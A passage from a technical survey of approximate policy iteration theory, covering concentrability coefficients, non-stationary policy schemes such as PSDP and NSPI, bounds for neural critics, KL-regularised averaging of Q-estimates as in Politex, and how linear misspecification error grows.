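Adding a constant feature to the critic solves the starting problem, because all estimates can then be lowered by the same amount until they satisfy the constraint everywhere. The required reduction is the largest violation multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$. If the largest violation is a single pair whose estimate exceeds its one-step backup by 1, every starting estimate must drop by 10 at $\gamma=0.9$, and by 100 at $\gamma=0.99$. With rewards between 0 and 1, that drop spans the whole range of possible values.

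## Which states' errors count, and how the schemes compare

RPI enforces a constraint at every state-action pair, and the API bound of $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ assumes a limit on the critic's error in every state. Regression provides neither, because most function approximators minimise an average squared error over sampled states. For this reason, Munos (2003), in *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration*, considered sup-norm results to have limited practical application.

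The harm from a large error in one state depends on how often the agent reaches that state. Szepesvari and Munos (2005), in *Finite Time Bounds for Sampling Based Fitted Value Iteration*, call good accuracy over the whole state space unrealistic and unnecessary.

### A bound for average errors

A weighted bound involves two distributions. The loss is an average over starting states drawn from $\mu$, while the training states come from $\nu$. (In CPI, the restart distribution plays the part of $\nu$.) In each round of API, the new policy may fall short of the best one-step lookahead in state $s$ by

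$$e_{k+1}(s)=(TV^{\pi_k})(s)-(T^{\pi_{k+1}}V^{\pi_k})(s)\ \ge\ 0.$$

This shortfall is at most twice the critic's largest error over the actions in state $s$. Let $\xi$ be an upper bound on the shortfall's average over $\nu$ in every round.

Scherrer gives a proof that follows the sup-norm argument but keeps track of where each error occurs. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under $\pi$, so that $(P_\pi V)(s)$ is the expected value of the next state. A single switch can lose at most the shortfalls that the new policy meets along its way:

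$$V^{\pi_k}-V^{\pi_{k+1}}\ \le\ \sum_{j=0}^\infty\gamma^jP_{\pi_{k+1}}^{\,j}\,e_{k+1}.$$

Call the left-hand side $\Delta_{k+1}$, and write $\ell_k$ for the loss $V^*-V^{\pi_k}$. The new loss splits into the old loss one step later, the new shortfall and the effect of the switch:

$$\ell_{k+1}\ \le\ \gamma P_{\pi^*}\ell_k+e_{k+1}+\gamma P_{\pi_{k+1}}\Delta_{k+1}.$$

Substituting the first inequality into the second, unrolling over $k$ rounds and averaging over $\mu$ gives

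$$\mathbb E_\mu\big[V^*-V^{\pi_k}\big]\ \le\ \sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\sum_{j=0}^\infty\gamma^{i+j}\,\mu P_{\pi^*}^{\,i}P_{\pi_{k-i}}^{\,j}\,e_{k-i}\ +\ \frac{\gamma^kR}{1-\gamma}.$$

The product $\mu P_{\pi^*}^{\,i}P_{\pi_{k-i}}^{\,j}$ is the distribution of the state that an agent reaches by following an optimal policy for $i$ steps and then the policy from round $k-i$ for $j$ steps. An error at a state counts only to the extent that such paths reach that state.

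Nobody knows these paths in advance, so the bound allows for all of them. Let $c(t)$ be the smallest number such that an agent that starts from $\mu$ and follows any $t$ policies, one per step, is never more than $c(t)$ times as likely to be in a state as $\nu$ is to sample it. There are $t+1$ ways to split $t$ steps between $i$ and $j$, and therefore

$$\mathbb E_\mu\big[V^*-V^{\pi_k}\big]\ \le\ \frac{C_2\,\xi}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{\gamma^kR}{1-\gamma},\qquad C_2=(1-\gamma)^2\sum_{t=0}^\infty(t+1)\gamma^tc(t).$$

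The weights $(1-\gamma)^2(t+1)\gamma^t$ sum to 1, so the concentrability coefficient $C_2$ is a weighted average of the $c(t)$. This bound has the same two horizon factors as the sup-norm bound, but using an average error adds the multiplier $C_2$.

### Small, large and infinite coefficients

The coefficient is small when transitions spread the agent over many states. For example, suppose $\mu$ and $\nu$ are uniform over a row of $N$ states, where going left leads to a random state in the left half and going right leads to a random state in the right half. No policy can make any state more than twice as likely as it is under $\nu$, so $C_2$ is at most 2 for every $N$.

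Suppose instead that each action moves the agent exactly one state left or right (or leaves it in place at an end). After $t$ steps, policies can bring the agent to the same state from up to $t+1$ starting states, so $c(t)=t+1$ until it reaches $N$. In a row of 1,000 states, $C_2$ is about 19 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 199 at $\gamma=0.99$. If every run starts in one known state, $C_2$ is 1,000.

$C_2$ can be infinite. One example is an infinite chain of states where every action leads from state $i$ to state $i+1$ and the actions differ only in their rewards. *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* uses deterministic transitions of this kind. Let the agent start in state 0, and let $\nu$ match its discounted occupancy exactly, so that $\nu(i)=(1-\gamma)\gamma^i$. The agent is in state $t$ after $t$ steps, so $c(t)=1/((1-\gamma)\gamma^t)$. The terms $\gamma^tc(t)$ therefore never shrink, which makes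 $C_2$ infinite. Sampling distant states more often can make $C_2$ finite. For example, if $\nu(i)$ is proportional to $\gamma^{i/2}$, then $C_2$ is about 74 at $\gamma=0.9$.

In some problems no choice of $\nu$ keeps $c(1)$ small. Scherrer describes a state with infinitely many actions, each leading to a different state. Since the probabilities in $\nu$ sum to 1, some of these states have arbitrarily small probability, so $c(1)$ is infinite. With 1,000 such actions, $c(1)$ is at least 1,000 for any $\nu$.

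The definition of $c(t)$ uses the largest ratio between two distributions, which can be pessimistic when the ratio is large in only a few rare states. Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári (2010), in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, replaced it with an average. If $w$ is the ratio of the visited distribution $\nu_t$ to $\nu$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb E_{\nu_t}|e|=\mathbb E_\nu\big[w\,|e|\big]\ \le\ \sqrt{\mathbb E_\nu[w^2]}\ \sqrt{\mathbb E_\nu[e^2]}.$$

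Earlier bounds for squared errors used the square root of the largest $w$ instead of $\sqrt{\mathbb E_\nu[w^2]}$. The new factor is never larger. Suppose $\nu$ is uniform over 1,000 states. If a policy spends 90% of its time evenly across them and the other 10% in one particular state, the old factor is 10 and the new one is 3.3. If it spends all its time in one state, both are about 32.

Farahmand and colleagues suggest that with $N$ states and uniform data, their loss bound grows like $N^{1/4}$ instead of $N^{1/2}$. This can't hold in general, because an error of $h$ in a single state has a root-mean-square size of only $h/\sqrt N$, but a policy that stays in that state can lose an amount proportional to $h$. Their bound also gives exponentially less weight to errors from early rounds, so they recommend collecting more samples or using a more powerful function approximator in later rounds.

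### Policies that change from step to step

Scherrer and Lesner showed that with an imperfect critic, policies that change over time have much better guarantees than fixed ones, even though every finite discounted problem has a fixed optimal policy. The simplest case is approximate value iteration, which runs as usual. Instead of using only the last greedy policy $\pi_k$, the agent cycles through the last $m$, taking its first action from $\pi_k$, its second from $\pi_{k-1}$ and so on back to $\pi_{k-m+1}$, and then starting again with $\pi_k$.

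This order repeats the backups that produced the value estimate. The estimate was never a prediction of what happens if the agent follows $\pi_k$ forever, but it is close to the value of following $\pi_k$, then $\pi_{k-1}$, and so on. Let $L$ be the loop's worst-state loss after many rounds, when every recent $\hat V$ is within $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of $V^*$. One backup brings the estimate within $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of $V^*$. The errors of the $m-1$ earlier backups in the loop add at most $(\gamma-\gamma^m)\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and whatever happens after $m$ steps counts with weight $\gamma^m$. Hence

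$$L\ \le\ \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}+\frac{(\gamma-\gamma^m)\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}+\gamma^m\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}+L\Big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad L\ \le\ \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^m)}.$$

| Policies in the loop | Multiplier on ε at γ = 0.9 | Multiplier on ε at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 19,800 |
| 10 | 27.6 | 2,071 |
| 100 | 18.0 | 312 |
| Limit | 18 | 198 |

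With $m=1$ this is the usual bound, and as $m$ grows it approaches $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. A loop about as long as the effective horizon brings the bound below $3.164\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

The chain that attains the usual bound shows how looping through recent policies helps. On this chain, value iteration can produce the same greedy policies as API. Each policy wrongly stays in one state, which is one further along the chain than the previous policy's. At $\gamma=0.9$, an agent that follows only the latest policy can be stuck forever and lose almost $180\varepsilon$. If the agent instead alternates between the last two policies, it stays for one step before the older policy moves it left. It never gets stuck again, and its loss is at most $18\varepsilon$.

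Policy iteration needs a change to the algorithm itself. Non-stationary policy iteration, NSPI($m$), evaluates the whole loop over the last $m$ policies, makes the next policy greedy for that estimate, and puts it at the front of the loop in place of the oldest one. With $m=1$, this is API. The worst-state loss now satisfies

$$L_{k+1}\ \le\ \gamma L_k+\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma^m}.$$

The last term in API's recursion was $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ because the new policy could repeat its mistake at every step. In the loop, the new policy acts only once every $m$ steps, but the agent must store $m$ policies and use a clock to track which one to follow.

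Policy Search by Dynamic Programming (PSDP) keeps every policy it computes. Bagnell and colleagues introduced it in 2003 for problems with a fixed number of steps, and Scherrer adapted it to discounted problems with no final step. After $k$ rounds, the policies form a plan $\sigma_k$ that uses $\pi_k$ for the first action, $\pi_{k-1}$ for the second, and so on down to $\pi_1$ for the last. The next round picks a policy that is approximately greedy for the value of this plan and adds it at the front. An agent that must act for more than $k$ steps can repeat the plan.

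Since the later part of the plan stays the same, the new policy can make a mistake only once. With $e_k$ now denoting the shortfall of $\pi_k$ against the best first action before $\sigma_{k-1}$, the proof is shorter than API's:

$$V^*-V^{\sigma_k}\ \le\ \gamma P_{\pi^*}\big(V^*-V^{\sigma_{k-1}}\big)+e_k,\qquad\text{so}\qquad V^*-V^{\sigma_k}\ \le\ \sum_{i=0}^{k-1}(\gamma P_{\pi^*})^ie_{k-i}+\frac{\gamma^kR}{1-\gamma}.$$

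This bound involves only the transitions of an optimal policy, while API's bound also involves those of every policy the algorithm might produce.

### What each scheme has to cover

The schemes' guarantees depend on four coefficients, from the most demanding to the least:

- $C_2$, defined above, which covers every sequence of policies and gives extra weight to distant steps.
- $C_1=(1-\gamma)\sum_t\gamma^tc(t)$, which covers every sequence of policies without the extra weight.
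- $C_1^*$, which has the same form as $C_1$ but covers only the states that an optimal policy reaches, step by step.
- $C^*$, the mismatch factor in CPI's guarantee, which covers only an optimal policy's discounted occupancy.

*Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* shows that if a coefficient in this list is finite, so are all those below it, but any coefficient except the last can be infinite even when the next one down is finite. A good choice of $\nu$ always makes $C^*$ finite. The table gives the orders of magnitude of the main guarantees, omitting constants and the size of the rewards.

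| Scheme | Coefficient | Horizon factor | Error | Rounds | Policies stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API | $C_2$ | $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ | $\xi$ | $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\frac1\xi$ | 1 |
| API | $C_1$ | $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ | $\xi\log\frac1\xi$ | $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\frac1\xi$ | 1 |
| CPI with fixed α | $C_1$ | $1/(1-\gamma)^3$ | $\xi$ | $\frac{1}{\alpha(1-\gamma)}\log\frac1\xi$ | one per round |
| CPI | $C^*$ | $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ | $\xi$ | $1/\xi^2$ | one per round |
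| PSDP | $C^*$ | $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ | $\xi\log\frac1\xi$ | $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\frac1\xi$ | one per round |
| PSDP | $C_1^*$ | $1/(1-\gamma)$ | $\xi$ | $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\frac1\xi$ | one per round |
| NSPI($m$) | $C_1^*$ plus a term that shrinks like $\gamma^m$ | $1/(1-\gamma)$ | $\xi$ | $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\frac1\xi$ | $m$ |

CPI's guarantee can therefore be finite where API's is infinite, but CPI's number of rounds grows like $1/\xi^2$, while API's grows like $\log(1/\xi)$. PSDP has the same coefficient as CPI and needs about as many rounds as API.

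The endless row makes the comparison concrete. With $\gamma=0.9$, $R=1$ and $\xi=0.01$, API needs 70 rounds, PSDP needs 77, and CPI may need up to 65 million. These are the resulting bounds on the loss, when values range from 0 to 10:

| Training distribution | API | CPI | PSDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the optimal occupancy ($C^*=1$, the others infinite) | none | 2.0 | 7.7 |
| Samples distant states more often ($C_2=74$, $C_1^*=38$, $C^*=1.9$) | 74 | 3.9 | 3.8 |

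API's actual loss would be at most 0.2 in either case, because actions in this row never change where the agent goes. The coefficients rank only the guarantees, so a scheme with a poor guarantee can still do well.

PSDP needs fewer rounds, so it also stores fewer policies, but the memory required can still be too much. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\xi=0.01$, it has to store 991 policies, which is a lot if each one is a large network. NSPI($m$) was designed for this situation. Its bound has an extra term that, as in API, depends on coverage of the states that any policies can reach, but only from step $m$ onwards and with a weight of $\gamma^m$. If the coefficients for those later steps are infinite, the term is infinite for every finite $m$.

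The comparison assumes that every scheme achieves the same $\xi$, which Scherrer considers its main limitation. CPI has to fit its greedy policy to the states that the current mixture visits when started from $\nu$, and drawing one such state takes $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average, while API and PSDP can draw states directly from $\nu$. The schemes also evaluate different kinds of policies, some of which may be harder to fit.

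### Tests on random problems

*Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* also compares the algorithms on Garnet problems, which are small, randomly generated decision problems whose exact values a computer can calculate. The 27 settings combined 50, 100 or 200 states with 2, 5 or 10 actions and 1, 2 or 10 possible next states for each action. Each setting had 30 random problems, and each algorithm ran 30 times on every problem, for 100 rounds per run. Adding noise to the values and projecting them onto a linear space with one-tenth as many dimensions as states imitated an imperfect critic. The training distribution $\nu$ was uniform.

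CPI with its original step size took several million rounds to stop in one trial on a 100-state problem, so the comparison used two faster versions. One searched for a good step size in each round, and the other fixed it at 0.1. A third method, API(0.1), also mixed in the greedy policy with a coefficient of 0.1, but fitted that policy to states drawn from $\nu$ instead of the states the current policy visits.

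Plain API was by far the most variable and tended to have the highest average loss. The two CPI versions had similar average final losses. The version with a step-size search usually converged within 10 rounds and always within 20, while the fixed-step version was much slower. PSDP matched their average loss with much less variation, which made it the best method overall. NSPI($m$) behaved less like API and more like PSDP as $m$ grew from 5 to 30, and with $m=30$ it did better than both versions of CPI.

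On average, API(0.1) did only slightly worse than CPI with the same fixed step. The two differ only in the states used for fitting, so most of the improvement over plain API in these problems seems to come from mixing. The theory gives no reason to expect this, since mixing alone doesn't improve API's coefficient by much.

The differences between the algorithms nearly vanished when each action had 10 possible next states, and they were largest when transitions were deterministic. This result fits the theory better, because random transitions spread every policy's visits over many states, which keeps all the coefficients small.

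Scherrer's earlier test used eight settings, all at $\gamma=0.99$. API again did worst and PSDP varied least, but CPI with a fixed step of 0.1 had the best average. PSDP's lower variability is therefore the more consistent finding. All these problems had at most 200 states, and the critic was always linear. Uniform sampling covered every state, which is rarely possible in larger problems.

### Bounds for neural critics

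Recent work derives $\xi$, or a similar error, from the size of a neural network and the amount of data. In a review, Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, split the error of each fit into approximation error (misspecification), statistical error from finite samples and optimisation error from imperfect training. For fitted Q-iteration, the policy loss is then at most

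$$\frac{2\gamma\,C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_j\sqrt{\text{approximation}_j+2\,\text{statistical}_j+\text{optimisation}_j}$$

plus a term that vanishes as the number of rounds grows. The coefficient $C$ has the same structure as $C_2$, with the average ratio of Farahmand and colleagues in place of the largest one. It still covers the futures of all policies, so a better network reduces the terms under the root but can't make up for missing states.

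The data required depends strongly on the dimension of the input. Suppose the regression targets have smoothness 2 (roughly, two bounded derivatives) and the input has six dimensions. In one analysis that Jiao and colleagues review, which limits the network's size and assumes independent samples, halving the bound on the loss takes 32 times as much data. In another, which allows very wide networks and correlated samples, it takes about 2,000 times as much.

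In API, fitting a critic to its own bootstrapped labels also penalises the labels' variance. Jiao and colleagues describe a remedy that trains a second network on the same labels and minimises the difference between the two squared losses. The variance appears in both losses, so it cancels. If the second network is flexible enough to fit the average label, the difference equals the squared Bellman residual.

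A small residual on the data still has to become a small error in the critic. *Schrödinger–Föllmer Actor–Critic* (2026) gives a short proof of this step. With $\delta=\hat Q-T^\pi\hat Q$ and $P^\pi$ now acting on state-action pairs, $\hat Q-Q^\pi=\sum_t\gamma^t(P^\pi)^t\delta$, so the critic's error is the discounted sum of the residuals that $\pi$ meets along its way. If $\pi$, starting from the evaluation distribution, never visits a pair more than $C$ times as often as the data do, then

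$$\|\hat Q-Q^\pi\|_{\text{evaluation}}\ \le\ \frac{\sqrt C}{1-\gamma}\,\|\hat Q-T^\pi\hat Q\|_{\text{data}},$$

where both norms are root-mean-square averages. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $C=4$, a residual of 0.01 allows an error of 2. This coefficient involves only the policy under evaluation, but that policy changes in every round.

Other analyses require coverage only of an optimal policy, as CPI's does. *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (2026) studies problems in which the agent can't observe the full state, and its critic bound includes an extra error because the network receives only a limited history. For the policy update, it assumes a bound on a coefficient $C_t$ that compares the optimal policy's distribution with that of the *current* policy, which collects the data. In the two-room problem, $C_t$ is infinite for a policy that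 never leaves the left room. The assumption therefore requires every policy the algorithm produces to keep visiting the states that the optimal policy visits.

*Neural Actor-Critic Learning with Minimax Critics and Reflected Langevin Sampling* (Huang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this assumption by using a restart scheme that keeps the data spread over the states and actions. The critic uses a second network to cancel the variance. The actor picks continuous actions by taking noisy steps in the direction that raises the critic's estimate, so the analysis has to control errors in the critic's gradient as well as in its values.

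The resulting guarantee bounds the policy loss in terms of $n$, the number of samples per round. With four state dimensions, two action dimensions and smoothness 3, the critic's mean squared error falls roughly like $n^{-1/2}$, so four times as much data halves it. Even if the critic's estimate has a single well-defined peak in every state, the bound on the policy loss falls only like $n^{-1/8}$, so halving it takes 256 times as much data. In two simulated environments with 100 runs each, the method achieved higher average returns than versions with a polynomial critic or uniformly random actions.

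## Regularising towards the previous policy so that errors average out

Most of the bounds so far depend on the size of the critic's error in each round, so an overestimate in one round never offsets an underestimate in another. But a critic trained on fresh data every round makes partly independent errors. If each update penalises the KL divergence from the previous policy, the resulting policy depends on the sum of all past Q-estimates, in which these errors partly cancel.

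### From a penalty to a sum

In each state $s$, let the new policy maximise

$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\hat Q_k(s,a)-\lambda\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_k(a\mid s)},$$

where $\lambda>0$ sets the strength of the penalty. TRPO also limits a KL divergence, but with the old policy's probabilities as the weights. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each action's probability must be the same, so $\hat Q_k(s,a)-\lambda\log(\pi/\pi_k)$ is constant across actions. Hence $\pi_{k+1}\propto\pi_k\,e^{\hat Q_k/\lambda}$, and starting from a uniform policy gives

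$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(\frac1\lambda\sum_{j=1}^k\hat Q_j(s,a)\Big).$$

This is a softmax of the average estimate at temperature $\lambda/k$. As the number of rounds $k$ grows, the temperature falls and the policy becomes nearly greedy with respect to the average.

CPI mixes probabilities instead, and the earlier one-state example shows the difference. Action A gives a reward of 1, B gives 0.8, and $\gamma=0.9$, so always taking B loses 2 in discounted return. Suppose each estimate is too high or too low by 0.11, with equal probability and independently of the others. In a quarter of the rounds, the critic underestimates A and overestimates B, so B looks better by 0.02 and the greedy policy takes it.

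A mixture of these greedy policies therefore takes B about 25% of the time and loses about 0.5, however many rounds it runs, because it averages decisions that the errors have already affected. CPI's check on fresh runs would reject the bad policies, but many implementations skip it. The KL penalty instead averages the estimates before the decision. After 100 rounds, their sum is about 20 higher for A than for B, with a standard deviation of 1.6, so at $\lambda=1$ the policy almost certainly takes B less than once in a million steps.

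### The average error in the bound

Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, proved what this averaging does to the policy loss. They analysed a form of value iteration in which the labels include the penalty too. Let $m_k(s)$ be the maximum of the penalised objective above. The next estimate is

$$\hat Q_{k+1}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}[m_k(s')]+\varepsilon_{k+1}(s,a),$$

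starting from $\hat Q_1=r+\varepsilon_1$. Write $S_k$ for the sum of the first $k$ estimates, $n$ for the number of actions, and

$$M_k(s)=\lambda\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_ae^{S_k(s,a)/\lambda}\Big),\qquad M_0=0,$$

which is a smooth version of $\max_aS_k(s,a)$ and at most $\lambda\ln n$ below it. Putting the softmax policy into the objective gives $m_k=M_k-M_{k-1}$. When we add up the estimates from all the rounds, these differences telescope:

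$$\frac{S_k(s,a)}{k}=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[\frac{M_{k-1}(s')}{k}\Big]+\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^k\varepsilon_j(s,a).$$

So the average estimate nearly satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, and its residual is the average error plus terms of order $1/k$. A greedy policy loses at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the residual. For estimates that stay between 0 and $R/(1-\gamma)$, the full calculation gives

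$$\|V^*-V^{\pi_{k+1}}\|_\infty\ \le\ \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\Big\|\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^k\varepsilon_j\Big\|_\infty+\frac1k\Big[\frac{\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{\lambda\ln n}{1-\gamma}\Big].$$

For ordinary value iteration with greedy policies, the corresponding bound is

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\sum_{j=1}^k\gamma^{k-j}\|\varepsilon_j\|_\infty+\frac{2\gamma^kR}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

If every error has norm $\varepsilon$, the discounted sum approaches $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which produces the familiar squared horizon factor. The KL bound has only one horizon factor on the errors, and it averages them before taking the norm. But the effect of the starting point fades more slowly, like $1/k$ instead of $\gamma^k$.

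For example, take $\gamma=0.9$, $R=1$, ten actions, 1,000 state-action pairs and $\lambda=0.1$, and let every error be $+0.1$ or $-0.1$. Average each pair's errors over the rounds. If the signs are independent, the largest of these averages is about 0.034 in size after 100 rounds and 0.011 after 1,000. If each pair has the same error in every round, every average stays at 0.1 in size.

| Errors | Greedy bound, 100 rounds | KL bound, 100 rounds | KL bound, 1,000 rounds |
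|---|---|---|---|
| Independent in each round | 20 | 1.6 | 0.31 |
| The same in every round | 20 | 2.9 | 2.1 |

The greedy bound is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 10. With a constant bias, the KL bound is still smaller because it has one fewer horizon factor, but more rounds can't bring it below 2. In the one-state example, suppose the critic always underestimates A by 0.11 and overestimates B by 0.11. The summed estimates then shift towards B by 0.02 per round. At $\lambda=1$, the policy takes B 88% of the time after 100 rounds and practically always after 1,000. Its loss approaches 2, close to the bound of 2.2.

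In practice, errors usually lie between these extremes. Sampling noise is nearly independent across rounds if each round uses new data, but less so if successive rounds reuse the same transitions. Misspecification can produce a similar error in every round.

The proof also requires the policy to be exactly the softmax of the sum and the labels to include the penalty, because otherwise the sum doesn't telescope. A linear critic easily meets the condition on the policy because adding its weight vectors gives the sum of its estimates. Neural network weights can't be added this way, so the agent must store old networks or train an actor that only approximates the softmax. Vieillard and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions fail for neural networks, and they supplement the theory with experiments.

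The bound doesn't justify a strong penalty either, because the bound grows with $\lambda$. In the example above, with $\lambda=100$, the last term alone is 23 after 100 rounds.

### Entropy and fixed references

Many algorithms also reward entropy, $-\sum_a\pi\log\pi$, to keep the policy random. Adding $\tau$ times the entropy to the objective changes the update to

$$\pi_{k+1}\ \propto\ \pi_k^{\beta}\,e^{(1-\beta)\hat Q_k/\tau},\qquad\beta=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\tau}.$$

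Repeating this gives a softmax of a moving average, $(1-\beta)\sum_j\beta^{k-j}\hat Q_j$, at the fixed temperature $\tau$. Old errors now fade, which helps if the early estimates were poor, but new errors no longer average out completely. At $\beta=0.9$, the moving average reduces the standard deviation of independent errors to 23% of its original size, and more rounds don't reduce it further.

The same telescoping argument shows that the moving average itself follows ordinary value iteration with an entropy bonus, and its error in each round is a moving average of the $\varepsilon_j$. The bound therefore again has a discounted sum and a squared horizon, but the norms now contain the smoothed errors. The target also changes to the policy that maximises reward plus entropy, which can earn up to $\tau\ln n/(1-\gamma)$ less reward than an optimal policy. This limit is 0.23 for $\tau=0.01$, ten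 actions and $\gamma=0.9$.

A penalty towards a *fixed* reference policy also changes which policy is optimal, whereas a penalty towards the previous policy vanishes once the policy stops changing. A fixed reference makes the penalised objective less sensitive to small critic errors. In a single state, if the estimates are within $\varepsilon$ of the true values, the softmax policy falls short of the best penalised objective by at most $\varepsilon^2/(2\lambda)$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$ this bound is 0.005, while a greedy choice can lose 0.2 in reward.

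*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the total shortfall in the KL-regularised objective can grow only logarithmically during learning. It assumes that the function class contains the true Q-function and is closed under the regularised Bellman operator, so it doesn't cover misspecification. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) finds that, when the regularised optimum is linear in known features, the strength of the penalty plays a similar role to the action gap in making learning tractable.

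### Politex and the online-learning view

*POLITEX* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2019) derives the softmax of summed Q-estimates from online learning. In prediction with expert advice, a learner repeatedly chooses an expert, then sees every expert's score. Its regret is the best single expert's total score minus its own. The exponential weights algorithm chooses each expert with probability proportional to the exponential of that expert's past total, which keeps the regret small for any sequence of scores. *POLITEX* runs this algorithm in every state, with actions as the experts and Q-estimates as the scores.

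The second form of the performance difference lemma explains why this works. It gives the loss of $\pi_k$ as $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average of $\sum_a(\pi^*(a\mid s)-\pi_k(a\mid s))\,Q^{\pi_k}(s,a)$ over the states that $\pi^*$ visits, so the weights on the states stay the same in every round. The total loss over $K$ rounds is therefore a fixed weighted average of the regrets in the individual states. If the estimates lie in a range of width $R/(1-\gamma)$, exponential weights with a suitable learning rate has a regret of at most $\frac{R}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{K\ln n/2}$ in each state. Replacing true Q-values with estimates costs at most $2\bar\varepsilon$ per round, so the average loss of the $K$ policies is at most

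$$\frac{2\bar\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}+\frac{R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{2K}}.$$

Here $\bar\varepsilon$ bounds the average error over the states that the optimal policy visits, for the actions of both policies. This is a much weaker requirement than a small error everywhere. The drawback is that the last term falls more slowly, like $1/\sqrt K$ rather than $1/K$. At $\gamma=0.9$ with $R=1$ and ten actions, that term takes about 11,500 rounds to fall to 1.

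Politex itself addresses undiscounted average cost over a single continuous run. The agent follows each policy for a phase of fixed length and then estimates that policy's Q-function. Longer phases give better estimates but fewer policy updates. With phases of about $\sqrt T$ steps in a run of $T$ steps, the regret per step falls like $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many steps. If the features leave an irreducible error $\varepsilon_0$, up to $2\varepsilon_0$ of regret per step remains however long the run is.

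The guarantee contains no concentrability coefficient, but it depends on strong assumptions about exploration. Under every policy, the influence of the starting state must fade at a common minimum rate, and for the linear critic in the paper, every policy's data must cover all directions in feature space. A deterministic policy violates the coverage condition if each state-action pair has its own feature. *Exploration-Enhanced Politex* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Lazić and colleagues, 2019) calls the assumption that all policies explore enough "often unrealistic".

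Experiments with Politex suggest that averaging makes learning more robust. On two queueing problems, with 50 runs each, Politex did about as well as a version that used only the latest estimate when both used the best learning rate. At higher learning rates, which make policies greedier, the version without averaging got worse. On the Atari game Ms Pac-Man, a Politex agent that averaged only its most recent networks scored higher than DQN and seemed more stable, although each method had only three runs.

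*Model-Free Linear Quadratic Control via Reduction to Expert Prediction* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Lazic and Szepesvari, 2019) describes an earlier method that makes each policy greedy with respect to the average of all previous value functions. On control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, it did far better than standard policy iteration but worse than a method that learned a model.

*Cautiously Optimistic Policy Optimization and Exploration with Linear Function Approximation* (Zanette, Cheng and Agarwal, 2021) removes the need for every policy to explore. The method combines exponential weights with bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states, and its guarantee still depends on an average error over the comparison policy's visits. For problems whose transitions are exactly linear in the features, the number of samples needed for a loss of $\varepsilon$ grows like $1/\varepsilon^3$, compared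 with $1/\varepsilon^{11}$ for the method it builds on. But the number of samples also grows like $1/(1-\gamma)^{13}$, a factor of $10^{13}$ at $\gamma=0.9$.

Exponential weights also works when rewards change over time. *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses a KL-like penalty for this setting that penalises moving away from the previous *occupancy measure*, rather than from each state's previous action probabilities. The same kind of telescoping argument works, but the analysis is considerably harder because its occupancy measures don't sum to 1.

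### How a representation error grows by √d

Averaging can't remove a misspecification error that repeats, so the size of that error matters. Suppose a linear critic has $d$ features, and for every policy some choice of weights predicts $Q^\pi$ within $\varepsilon$ at every state-action pair. The agent has to find good weights from measurements at a limited number of pairs, and the fitted critic can be much less accurate at other pairs.

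Suppose $d=100$ and the critic is fitted to values measured at 100 state-action pairs, each with a different feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. Each measurement can differ from the best linear model by $\varepsilon$. A new pair whose features all equal 0.1 has a feature vector of the same length, and the critic predicts its value as 0.1 times the sum of the 100 measurements. If every measurement is $\varepsilon$ above the linear model, the prediction is $10\varepsilon$ above it, which is $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. The true value at the new pair can itself be $\varepsilon$ below the linear model, so the total error can reach $11\varepsilon$. Repeating the measurements doesn't reduce this error, because they differ from the linear model by the same amount each time.

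Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, show that a good choice of measurement points limits the growth to this order for any set of features. Let $\rho(x)$ be the weight that the fit gives to a measured feature vector $x$, and let $G=\sum_x\rho(x)\,xx^\top$. If the linear model is off by $\Delta(x)$ at each point, with $|\Delta(x)|\le\varepsilon$, these errors change the least-squares prediction at $b$ by

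$$\Big|\sum_x\rho(x)\,\Delta(x)\,b^\top G^{-1}x\Big|\ \le\ \varepsilon\sum_x\rho(x)\,\big|b^\top G^{-1}x\big|\ \le\ \varepsilon\sqrt{b^\top G^{-1}b}.$$

The last step uses Jensen's inequality. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that some choice of weights makes $b^\top G^{-1}b$ at most $d$ for every available feature vector $b$. Relaxing this bound to $2d$ reduces the number of points to about $4d\ln\ln d+16$. If noise changes each measurement by at most $\eta$, the critic's error is then at most $\varepsilon+(\varepsilon+\eta)\sqrt{2d}$ everywhere.

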